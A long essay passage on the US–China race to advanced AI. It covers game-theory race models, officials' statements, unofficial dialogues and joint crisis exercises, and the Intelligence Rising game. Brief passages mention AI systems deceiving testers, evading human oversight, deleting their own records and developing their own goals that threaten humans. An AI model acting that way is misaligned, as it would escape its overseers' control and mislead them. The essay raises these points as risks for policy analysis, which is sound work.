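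The prisoner's dilemma ends if going fast alone carries more than a 20 percent chance of a disaster that leaves the government with nothing, because the 5 is then worth less than 4 on average. At 40 percent, for example, it is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when self-interest would lead countries to a moratorium, assigns racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the example this lowers the 5 only to 4.25, so the dilemma remains. But if a government counts disaster as a loss of 5 instead of as zero, the same 15 percent lowers the figure to 3.5, and being careful is the better choice once the other side is at least 80 percent likely to be careful. So two governments could agree on the odds and still choose differently, because one thinks that losing control of AI would be worse, or that winning is worth less, than the other does.

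The example leaves out that a disaster in one country may spread to the other. That would lower the remaining numbers too, including the careful side's 0.

Another argument is that racing itself makes disaster more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes this from a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. Trouble begins when the first exceeds the second. Developers use their current AI systems to help with safety research. If development runs twice as fast, each generation has half as long to help before the next replaces it, so less safety work gets done at every level of capability. An official who accepted this argument would have a reason to lower the 5 without learning anything new about China.

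### When knowing more about a rival adds to the danger

Beliefs about a rival's strength affect a race differently from beliefs about its intentions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They were surprised to find that the danger can grow as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

Each team has a capability, which is a number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions lower its score. The team with the highest score wins by building its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30 percent risk of disaster.

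In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on the level of enmity. At enmity 0 the team does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

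| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, both teams stay completely safe because of their ignorance. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it already wins half the time, and in those cases it would now face a one-in-ten risk of disaster, which would cancel the gain.

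When the teams know everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Suppose its capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.3. The rival can score 1.3 by dropping all precautions. At enmity 1 the leader has to match that score, so it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. At enmity 0.5 it can keep its safety level at 0.4, because the rival would rather let it win than take the even greater risk needed to overtake it.

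Openness can be safer than secrecy when capability matters little, as in the last row. There, an unskilled team that takes no precautions beats the most skilled team taking every precaution, and it is safer for all teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

This complicates the first premise. Guest and Williams suggested that racing may be most intense where a country overestimates its rival. In the model, a team either knows a capability or does not, so no team holds a mistaken belief. But the results suggest that the effect of correcting one would depend on the direction of the correction. American officials could take more care if they learned that China was further behind than they had feared, but they would have a reason to take less if they learned that it was closer.

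The result applies only to information about strength. The teams in the model already know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, so the result doesn't apply to exercises that teach players about that danger. Exercises that build trust may lower enmity, which always reduces the risk in the model. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between nations, and note that keeping capabilities secret can get in the way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

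Real rivals have partial knowledge of each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of a race that endangers everyone, assumes that competitors see a new capability only after its developer has put it on the market. That seems closer to the position of the American and Chinese governments, which can test each other's public models but have to guess what the other side's laboratories are still developing.

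### What American leaders want

In the foreword to his July 2025 AI plan, Trump wrote that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes this and similar statements from others in his administration. David Sacks warned that if Americans hobbled themselves with unnecessary rules, the Chinese would take advantage and win. Vice President J.D. Vance told an audience in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Xiao Qian complains in the Tsinghua collection that talk of winning now dominates American policy discussions.

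Sacks's warning fits either game, because someone who expects China to go fast will go fast in both, to get 2 instead of 0. To tell the games apart, we would need to know what Sacks would do if he were sure that China would hold back. Trump's foreword comes closer to answering this. A country that wants unchallenged dominance has a reason to go fast even then, which suggests the payoff of 5 in the prisoner's dilemma.

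A low estimate of the danger helps keep the 5 high. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House, told Time that most people in the administration thought talk of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed human abilities, was overblown. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan saw a distinct possibility that the darker view of AI was correct. He also wanted to win, but he saw no point in winning with an AI that works against people. For someone who thinks like Sullivan, the 5 already includes a good deal of safety, and a careless victory is worth less.

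Trump has shifted a little since. In September 2026 he was still posting that "we are leading China, and all others". On 14 October he told a rally in Arizona that AI could become "too super" and that people had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. He also said in the speech that the United States was ahead.

Events after January 2025 resemble the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Many people in Washington had assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as some of OpenAI's best, at a much lower cost by DeepSeek's own figures. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that the government should therefore cut regulations. The administration was inclined to do so anyway, so it is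 hard to tell how much difference the news made.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag in AI differ partly because some measure performance and others measure time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories say they trail the Americans by months or more. Both can be true, since the last few percent on a test may take months to gain.

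Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap between the US and China "narrow and fragile". Chinese developers may have narrowed it partly by using American models. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from those models by distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's answers.

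The size of the lead matters because some Americans would slow down only if it were large. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow AI development by no more than their lead over China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or even winning.

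Qian goes through the reasons people give. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Some well-known researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. She concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical, because people who are anxious about losing pick out the evidence that confirms their fear.

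If Qian is right, Americans hold the kind of mistaken belief that the first premise requires, and it leads them to oppose slowing down. But the evaluations she cites are public and have not changed many minds. An exercise might do better, since people may listen to a Chinese counterpart in person when they would ignore a chart. It might not, especially as Chinese participants have little reason to dwell on their country's weaknesses.

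### Whether China is racing to AGI

Many Chinese experts have said that China does not share the American goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Americans who talk about winning an AI race usually assume that it does.

At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, the moderator, Ryan Hass, said that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about how soon, or even whether, AGI would arrive. Lu Chuanying, then at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, shared this scepticism. He thought current methods would keep improving at producing text and images but would not lead to AGI.

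Dong Ting of Tsinghua University offered two explanations for the gap. She said Chinese thinkers tend to see intelligence as learning from experience, which never ends, so they doubt the idea of a finished AGI. She also said Chinese start-ups have to earn revenue soon because their investors are less patient, while American ones can wait longer. According to her, many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years but doubted that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, were the only way there. Xiao Qian described a fierce debate inside China. The gap was therefore a difference in tendency between two groups of experts, and there was disagreement within each group.

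By Ball's account, most of Trump's officials in 2025 did not believe in an intelligence explosion either, so the gap may not have been between governments. Schneider said at the webinar that whether a system counts as AGI matters less than whether leaders believe it does and hand decisions over to it.

#### The case that it is not

In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) cites an unnamed expert from a leading Chinese university who told a meeting in Tokyo that hundreds of Chinese companies were competing to sell AI with immediate uses, above all in robotics and manufacturing. The expert said the big firms were also pursuing AGI, but that the idea of AGI was not driving Party policy or most investors' decisions.

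The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, contrasts an American pursuit of a single major breakthrough with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that pay for themselves. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes Chinese officials as intent on control and on using AI as widely as possible in the economy. Lu, in his June 2026 essay in the Tsinghua collection, calls the American approach "model-centric" and notes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

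An indirect test came in April 2025, when a group of American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the two countries race to superintelligence. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions about it. Many left out the race between the countries, and two mainstream sites carried a version of the timeline with everything about China removed. Yet the original website remained accessible in China, where a government that regarded AGI as an urgent matter of national security might have imposed tighter controls. The analysis treats this evidence as ambiguous and finds no clear sign that Beijing had "woken up" to such a race.

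#### The case that it is

The largest Chinese AI companies openly say they are pursuing AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" behind AGI, and that its competitor Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a share listing on pursuing AGI. Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). Mint reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

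Even the experts who stress practical uses describe a contest. Di wants the Chinese government to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing in other directions, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy. A shortage of chips gives Chinese firms a reason to concentrate on applications for now, but they might not keep to applications if they had the chips.

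The two cases conflict less than they seem to. China's leading companies are pursuing AGI, while the state has mostly been pursuing adoption and independence from American technology. Both hurry because they fear falling behind, so China is in a race, but there is little sign of a state-run project aimed at AGI. An American who believes in such a project probably overestimates how fast China would go if the United States slowed down. Correcting that belief would raise *p* in the assurance game, but it would not persuade anyone who wants dominance for its own sake.

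#### How views of the danger have moved

Chinese institutions have become more explicit about the danger. China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control, and its September 2026 update mentions deception, according to Mint. In February 2026, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed their conversation under the headline "Better slow than sorry". In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though some readers take it as the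 journal's own view rather than a policy change.

Lu has also changed his view. In January 2025 he doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. By June 2026 he was writing that AGI had become an issue "of paramount strategic importance", although he still thought it very uncertain that anyone would achieve it.

Talks and exercises may have contributed to this, but the gap in technology is a simpler explanation. Zilan Qian told Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts because their systems are further ahead. If so, Chinese developers will start to share the worry as their own models improve. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories still regard an AI catastrophe as a problem for the country in the lead.

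A stronger belief in AGI can also increase the incentive to race. A Chinese official who leaves an exercise convinced that AGI is near has learned that it might escape human control, which lowers the value of going fast alone. But the official has also learned that the first country to build it might dominate the rest, which raises that value. So far the warnings have not included a call for restraint. The Qiushi article does not propose slowing down, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in systems far beyond it, which are supposed to pose the gravest risks of losing control.

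## Unofficial dialogues and the exercises Americans and Chinese play together

Participants in two unofficial dialogues on military AI have publicly described how Americans and Chinese played through crises together. Their accounts are the best evidence available for the argument's second premise, that exercises correct mistaken beliefs. Most of the crises begin when a weapon or an algorithm goes wrong in a military confrontation. None of the games they describe is about the race itself or about an AI with its own goals, which is the danger Qiushi raised in November 2026.

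### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled on a Brookings panel in January 2025 that people from Brookings then approached the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, about a dialogue on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026, about one every six months. The teams meet in neutral countries, though they met online for a period during the pandemic. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the work.

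Chris Meserole, one of the founders, said on the panel that they chose a dialogue between two countries because useful norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two powers before reaching the rest of the world.

According to Xiao, the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts and the American side on more than 20. Not all the Chinese experts travel, but they meet among themselves between rounds, so what a few people learn in Munich can reach colleagues in Beijing who have never met the Americans.

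#### Private ground rules

The two teams agreed at the start to keep the talks private, and they published nothing for a few years. Meserole thinks this took pressure off the participants. He also thinks the dinners and side conversations at the first meetings helped, because the participants already knew one another when the pandemic moved the talks online. According to the 2024 Brookings commentary, the teams were also discreet in order to help the two governments gain the confidence to discuss these subjects directly.

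Politics affected the talks despite the ground rules. Xiao said that new sanctions sometimes made the discussions harder. Ryan Hass, who has taken part for seven years, said in Brookings' podcast from Geneva that progress was jagged, because some meetings seem to achieve nothing and then there is a sudden advance.

Privacy also limits what outsiders can learn. The teams have published glossaries and essays, but apparently no complete scenario or record of play. Nearly everything known about their games comes from a few people who designed or played them and want the dialogue to continue.

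#### Memos on how AI fails

Before the first rounds, the teams exchanged memos on AI failures. The experts could use these memos to answer people at home who wanted to hurry, claiming that the other side did not understand the technology. Meserole said the participants managed to counter some of those who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready.

A memo probably serves this purpose better than a conversation. Experts can check a memo with colleagues before sending it, and its readers can show it to an official who was not at the meeting. Because each side sent memos to the other, the experts also came closer to a common understanding.

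The memos do not address another version of the argument for hurrying, in which Chinese experts could understand the failures while the People's Liberation Army chooses to accept them. In the assurance game, a memo removes one reason for a low *p*, the belief that the rival is ignorant. But *p* also depends on whether the rival's generals listen to its experts. Jacquelyn Schneider pointed out on the panel that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the group was still waiting for comparable statements from China. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian mentions a Chinese position paper on the subject, so Schneider presumably meant something more detailed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before use in the field.

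Members of the dialogue have since proposed that governments take up this work. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a military crisis involving AI into initiation, action, effect and response, and asks which causes the two governments should tackle first. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden and has led the American team, replies that the governments could compile a joint catalogue of failures and incidents and exchange documents on how each tests its military AI, without handing over the code.

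#### The glossary

The teams noticed early that they were using the same words for different things. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the example of the five original nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

The two AI teams settled for something easier, parallel glossaries in which each side writes its own definitions. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they compared six terms, including autonomous weapons systems and human-machine interaction. The American list first appeared that August and grew by nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) explains that the teams proposed 20 terms about risk at the twelfth round and each then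 defined nine of them.

The two sides define even the word "weapon" differently, which shows why this work was worth doing. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), divides weapons into offensive and defensive ones, but the American glossary does not. A Chinese expert who proposed limits on offensive autonomous weapons might therefore think the proposal was clear, while an American would ask which weapons it covered, because the same drone can defend a ship or attack one.

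Some of the glossary's American definitions would surprise other Americans. It defines an existential risk as any event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or make half of the world's infrastructure or habitable environment unusable. Most writing on the subject uses the term to mean human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Two experts could therefore agree that a danger is "existential" while having very different disasters in mind.

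Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in 2023, said on the panel that the aim was to understand why the two sides define terms differently. Her example was "meaningful human control". The American definition, which is far stricter than anything Bessent described after Shenzhen, requires the people operating a weapon to make informed, conscious decisions about its use and to know enough about the target to judge whether an attack is lawful. They must also be properly trained, and the weapon must have been tested.

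Translation is another difficulty. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) notes that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean both safety and security. An American who hears that China wants to discuss AI security may think of hackers and biological weapons, when the speaker also meant chatbots that give dangerous advice.

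Parallel definitions do not settle any of these differences. In a real incident, officials with both glossaries would know that the other side might use a word differently, but they would still have to agree on one meaning for any procedure they wrote together.

#### From hypotheticals to games

Schneider started with what she called relatively simple hypotheticals, which participants discussed rather than played as full games. Some involved the accidental use of an AI-guided conventional weapon, and others involved disinformation produced with AI. She recalled that one of the first attempts included nuclear weapons, and that she had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss their use. The group was ready, and participants could discuss in a hypothetical what they would have found too sensitive in an ordinary session.

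The hypotheticals later grew into in-person games in which mixed teams had to work out how an AI system's mistake in a conventional war might lead to unintended escalation.

When Americans and Chinese play on the same team, they learn how the other reasons before anyone acts. In a game between national teams, an American sees only the Chinese team's move, such as a fleet leaving port, and has to guess the reason. On a mixed team, the American hears a Chinese colleague argue for sending the fleet, perhaps because silence from the other side looks like guilt, and the two must agree on a single order. But a mixed team resembles no real government, so this format cannot test whether American and Chinese leaders would misread each other in the same situation.

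Schneider also left the origin of the accident open so that nobody had to defend their own country. As a result, the players never face the hardest decision in a real accident, which is whether a government should admit that the weapon was its own.

The Americans wrote some of the scenarios and the Chinese wrote others, so each side had a say in which dangers the group discussed. Schneider found that writing a scenario also forced her own team to decide what worried it most. She said the differences between the two sides' scenarios and the misperceptions that came out during play were revealing too.

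Schneider gave no examples. The most direct evidence for the second premise would be a specific false belief that players on one side held about the other and dropped after playing. Her account supports the weaker claim that the games reveal misperceptions.

Not everyone in the dialogue thinks scenarios are the best approach. Sisson writes that her four-phase model discourages people from describing events, real or imagined, so that they discuss concepts and values instead. Her colleague Sun Chenghao views scenarios more favourably in his reply. He accepts that no set of scenarios can cover every plausible future, but he proposes that states hold joint crisis simulations to reduce suspicion, and he suggests simulating accidents along land borders or in disputed waters.

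#### A Chinese player's account

Lu Chuanying played in these games and talked about them on the panel. He was most impressed by the discussion, in which people from very different backgrounds took different roles. He said it helped him understand how a conflict between two countries might unfold once both use AI. AI would give commanders better information faster, but it would also create uncertainties that could lead to escalation.

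Lu remembered that nobody in the room wanted events to get out of control, and that almost everyone repeatedly stressed the need for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve what the system does. He concluded that countries should restrain themselves in developing and using military AI, and that the world urgently needs rules.

These lessons are sensible, but the Chinese government had been calling for human control and restraint for years, so it is hard to tell what the games changed in Lu's thinking. His report that the other players felt the same way may be more telling. If he had suspected that American experts would take the risk of relying on an AI system to win a battle, he had now watched them refuse. That would raise his estimate of *p*, at least for the Americans who played.

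Lu also compared AI with cyberspace, his own field, where states spent years negotiating rules of responsible behaviour. He said governments ended up accusing one another because they had no technical means to check who had kept the rules. He hopes for better results on AI safety because its questions are more technical and nobody wants the systems to get out of control.

### Green-Land and Blue-Land

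The other dialogue known to have used joint exercises ran the role-play about a dead pilot. DefenseScoop reported on it in May 2024, when its members met in Thailand at about the same time as officials met in Geneva. DefenseScoop did not name the organisers. Its sources were Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior American official who asked to remain anonymous. Only the anonymous official described the exercise, and no Chinese player has described it publicly.

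The group added AI to its agenda around 2018. According to the former official, the Americans used scenarios and case studies to show that general principles would not help their militaries in a real situation.

The exercise involved two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. The country that owned the weapon had to prove that an algorithm was at fault, but the players saw that nothing it said after the event would convince the other side. The evidence would have to come from existing safety standards and earlier openness about how the weapon was designed and tested.

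Unlike in Schneider's games, the players in this one know whose weapon failed, and the invented names spare national pride. The players also learned a different lesson, that distrust would survive even a truthful explanation, which gave both sides a practical reason to prepare one in advance. They did not find their rivals more trustworthy than they had thought.

By then the group had moved from definitions to standards for testing military AI. One proposal dealt with what should happen after an accident. The former official said China would not let American investigators examine the wreckage, and the United States would not let Chinese investigators do so either. Each country would therefore need another way to trust that the other had found the cause and would not return the weapon to service before repairing it. The Americans hoped to move towards final standards in Thailand.

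An article on China-US Focus, a website about US–China relations, also supports such exercises, arguing for practice over principles and describing simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges.

The former official described a dispute about error rates in which a Chinese participant said that a safety level of 75 percent would be enough. The Americans asked whether he really accepted a 25 percent risk of an accident, and he replied by asking what the result would be, "One dead American?" He may have been joking. But both delegations could have signed a statement that military AI must be safe and reliable without noticing that they might have very different error rates in mind.

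### Other channels

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading AI scientists from China and the West. They differ from the military dialogues in their membership and in their main product, a public statement that the scientists sign together. Guest and Williams note that some company representatives also signed the statement from the Beijing meeting, which was unusual because few leaders of Chinese AI companies had then spoken about catastrophic risk. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, names these meetings among the places where experts already discuss the technical side of misuse. There is no public sign that the meetings include simulation exercises.

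The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, the two delegations agreed on recommendations, including a high-level dialogue on loss of control among experts from leading laboratories and the field of AI safety, kept separate from the disputes between the two governments. The agreement records discussions but no exercise.

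Members of an American delegation spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control, and left convinced that the two countries had common cause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reported that Chinese officials and scholars met an American group that included the Asia Society in August 2026 for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on its agenda. Neither source mentions an exercise.

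The people who take part in these exercises therefore mostly attend different meetings from the people who build AI. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) observes that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI are foreign-policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or company representatives. A retired general can judge how a navy would react to a stray missile, but is less able to say whether an AI agent would delete its own records or how long its developer would need to find out.

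### The missing exercise

No joint American and Chinese exercise about a race to AGI is publicly known. Somebody may have held one in private, since both military dialogues kept their work quiet for years. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have discussed AGI, but no participant has described a game about it.

Americans do play such games without Chinese participants. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series at RAND, an American research organisation, in which a simulated national security adviser leads the players through a crisis caused by advanced AI. The purpose is to work out how the United States should prepare.

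Players would stand to gain different things in a joint game about the race than in one about an accident. In the Green-Land exercise, neither country wanted the pilot dead. Schneider said that designers can build games around competition, but that the Brookings–Tsinghua games were meant to show which dangers the two countries share. Focusing on shared dangers makes it easier to play together. It also means that the players already prefer restraint at the start, as in an assurance game, and only have to learn that the others prefer it too.

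In a race, a team that skips its safety tests might win something it badly wants. An exercise could have two teams each run a laboratory a few months from AGI and find signs that its newest model has been deceiving its testers. Repairing the fault would take half a year. A team that expects the other to stop for repairs could stop as well or use the half-year to win. Its choice would suggest whether going fast alone is worth 3 or 5 to the players, which the accident games do not show. That value determines whether the two sides are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

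Some methods that work in exercises about accidents would also be harder to use. Players on mixed teams would have no country to compete for. Invented country names would conceal little, because everyone would recognise the country that is short of chips. Many of the Chinese experts, including Lu in early 2025, also doubted that AGI was close enough to plan for. That doubt is now less of an obstacle, since Lu calls AGI a strategic issue and Xiao reports that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories discuss it openly.

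The closest thing to a plan is Xiao's May 2026 suggestion that the governments hold "joint or parallel scenario exercises" on AI risks. In parallel exercises, each country would presumably play the same scenario at home, and the two would then compare results. These would reveal less than joint exercises about how the other side thinks, but each government could use its own officials and engineers without letting the other watch them.

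### Whether the talks leak secrets

Critics worry that such meetings give a rival useful knowledge. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, take this concern seriously, and some of their reasons apply directly to the methods described above.

Know-how can leak through safety research. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots less likely to do harm but also more useful, so an expert who explains the technique to a rival improves the rival's products as well as their safety. Participants may also reveal how capable a country's systems are, either deliberately, hoping to build trust, or accidentally while describing laboratories' work. The rival may then invest in countermeasures, or act more boldly because it has less reason to fear a surprise.

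The memos on how AI fails come close to one of these dangers. Guest and Williams warn that a country which reveals a weakness in, for example, the AI that runs its power grid shows its rival where to strike. Whether a memo does this depends on how specific it is. It is public knowledge that image-recognition software can fail in conditions missing from its training data, but the fact that a particular missile's software fails in heavy rain is a military secret.

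Guest and Williams consider it fairly safe to discuss how an AI accident might unfold, how to detect when a system starts behaving abnormally, how to stop AI systems from causing harm when they interact, and how to test whether a model could evade human oversight. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* would leave the evaluation of dangerous capabilities to government talks and have Track 2 participants explore new approaches to safety.

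Exercises have an advantage here because their designers can invent the facts. The weapon in the Green-Land game did not need to match any real one, and in a game about AGI, the designers could specify at the start how far each laboratory has got. The players still use their own judgement, so a former defence official who always asks the same question before authorising a strike reveals something about how the real system works.

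Leaks may also affect the race itself, though Guest and Williams point out that formal models give different results. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about a rival often adds to the danger. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, disclosure is harmful only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of being first. Guest and Williams consider national security the stronger reason for caution.

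Their analysis covers what people say in the sessions but not spying on the participants, whose phones and laptops may be worth more to an intelligence service than their remarks. The former official in the DefenseScoop article assumes that somebody at every meeting is there to collect information. He does not mind, because the Americans want their message to reach the Chinese government, and an intelligence report may get it there faster. That attitude is reasonable when the information collected is an argument for testing weapons properly, but not when it is the contents of a participant's laptop.

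### Whether the Chinese participants can speak freely

If Chinese experts can only repeat their government's position, the Americans will learn nothing from an exercise that they couldn't read in a newspaper, and the Chinese players may go home with private doubts they can't mention to anyone. Some moments on the Brookings panel fit this worry. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differ, nobody answered at first. Schneider then said nobody on the panel could speak for either side's military, and talked about American policy. None of the Chinese panellists answered the question.

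Other moments fit it less well. Lu stressed that he spoke only for himself, then told the same audience that he did not believe current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao replied that other Chinese scientists firmly believed the opposite. Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety China newsletter, likewise treats Chinese experts' views as contributions to a domestic debate, not official policy.

Xiao has also criticised both governments in print. In September 2026 she wrote that Beijing had not yet publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the official AI dialogue, and that this had let the United States shape much of the discussion. Her criticism is mild and urges the government to defend China's interests better, but it contradicts the idea that Chinese participants can only recite official positions. R. David Edelman said in the Geneva podcast that he had heard from Beijing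 that the technology was moving faster than the government could keep up with, and he thought it important that Chinese interlocutors had said so.

How freely people can speak probably depends on the subject. The Party has no fixed answer to the scientific question of whether AGI is near, so Chinese experts can probably discuss it openly. But a Chinese expert who doubted that Chinese commanders would report an accident honestly to their superiors would be unwise to say so to a room full of Americans. A game can help a little, because the player can have a Blue-Land general hide the accident and let the others draw their own conclusions. It helps less if the player has come with instructions. Similarly, a scenario that Chinese experts wrote by themselves would reveal what they fear, but if they had to clear it with officials, it would show what the government is willing to discuss.

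The Americans are not entirely free either. Many are former officials who must still protect the secrets they learned in office, and some may hope to return to government. According to Xiao, researchers from either country may fear for the reputation of their university or company, or worry that attending a meeting will make their next visa harder to get. She proposes holding more meetings online or in third countries. That would make it easier to attend, but participants who have to report to superiors at home would still have to do so.

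## Exercises that simulate the race to advanced AI

Western researchers have built several games about the race to advanced AI, and when China appears in them, Western players usually play its role. The games therefore reveal little about whether Americans and Chinese can correct their beliefs about each other. They are more useful for testing the fourth premise, that shared beliefs are enough to make agreement possible, because many of the players already think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the game with the fullest published record, players usually raced despite that belief.

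### Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began role-playing AI strategy in 2017 and turned the exercise into a structured tabletop game, Intelligence Rising, in 2019. It is mainly a teaching game, meant to help players explore plausible futures and take the risk of catastrophe more seriously. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours.

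A game usually has eight to twelve players in four teams. Two teams govern the United States and China, and two run technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team may take two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a naval blockade. The limit is meant to make attention scarce, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on recruiting researchers has none left for safety.

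The teams also divide their research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries make others possible. The fourth and last level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

After negotiating, each team commits to its choices without seeing the other teams' choices, and it can keep some of its own secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, often with dice. If China tries to hack Alphabet, for example, the outcome depends on each side's cyber power and a dice roll. New AI products create problems such as misinformation, which make the world less stable until somebody deals with them. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

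#### How a turn produces a race

The following turn and its numbers are invented, but they follow the game's rules. Alphabet and Tencent are each one discovery away from radically transformative AI, and two pieces of safety research are still missing. Each company has ten units of research effort. The discovery takes eight units, and each piece of safety research takes five.

In the negotiation, Alphabet's players propose that each company do one piece of safety research and share the result. Neither company would then have enough resources left to make the discovery, so both would make it a turn later, after completing the safety work. Tencent's players agree, and so do the two governments.

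The teams separate to write down their orders. One of Alphabet's players says that Tencent may be lying, in which case China will have the technology two years before the United States. Another says that if Tencent is telling the truth, Alphabet can take the lead and get Tencent's safety research as well. Both are reasons to pursue the discovery, so Alphabet secretly spends eight units on it.

In an assurance game, Alphabet would defect only out of fear that Tencent will, so more trust in Tencent would help. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alphabet is also tempted to defect while Tencent cooperates, and that opportunity looks better the more Alphabet trusts Tencent.

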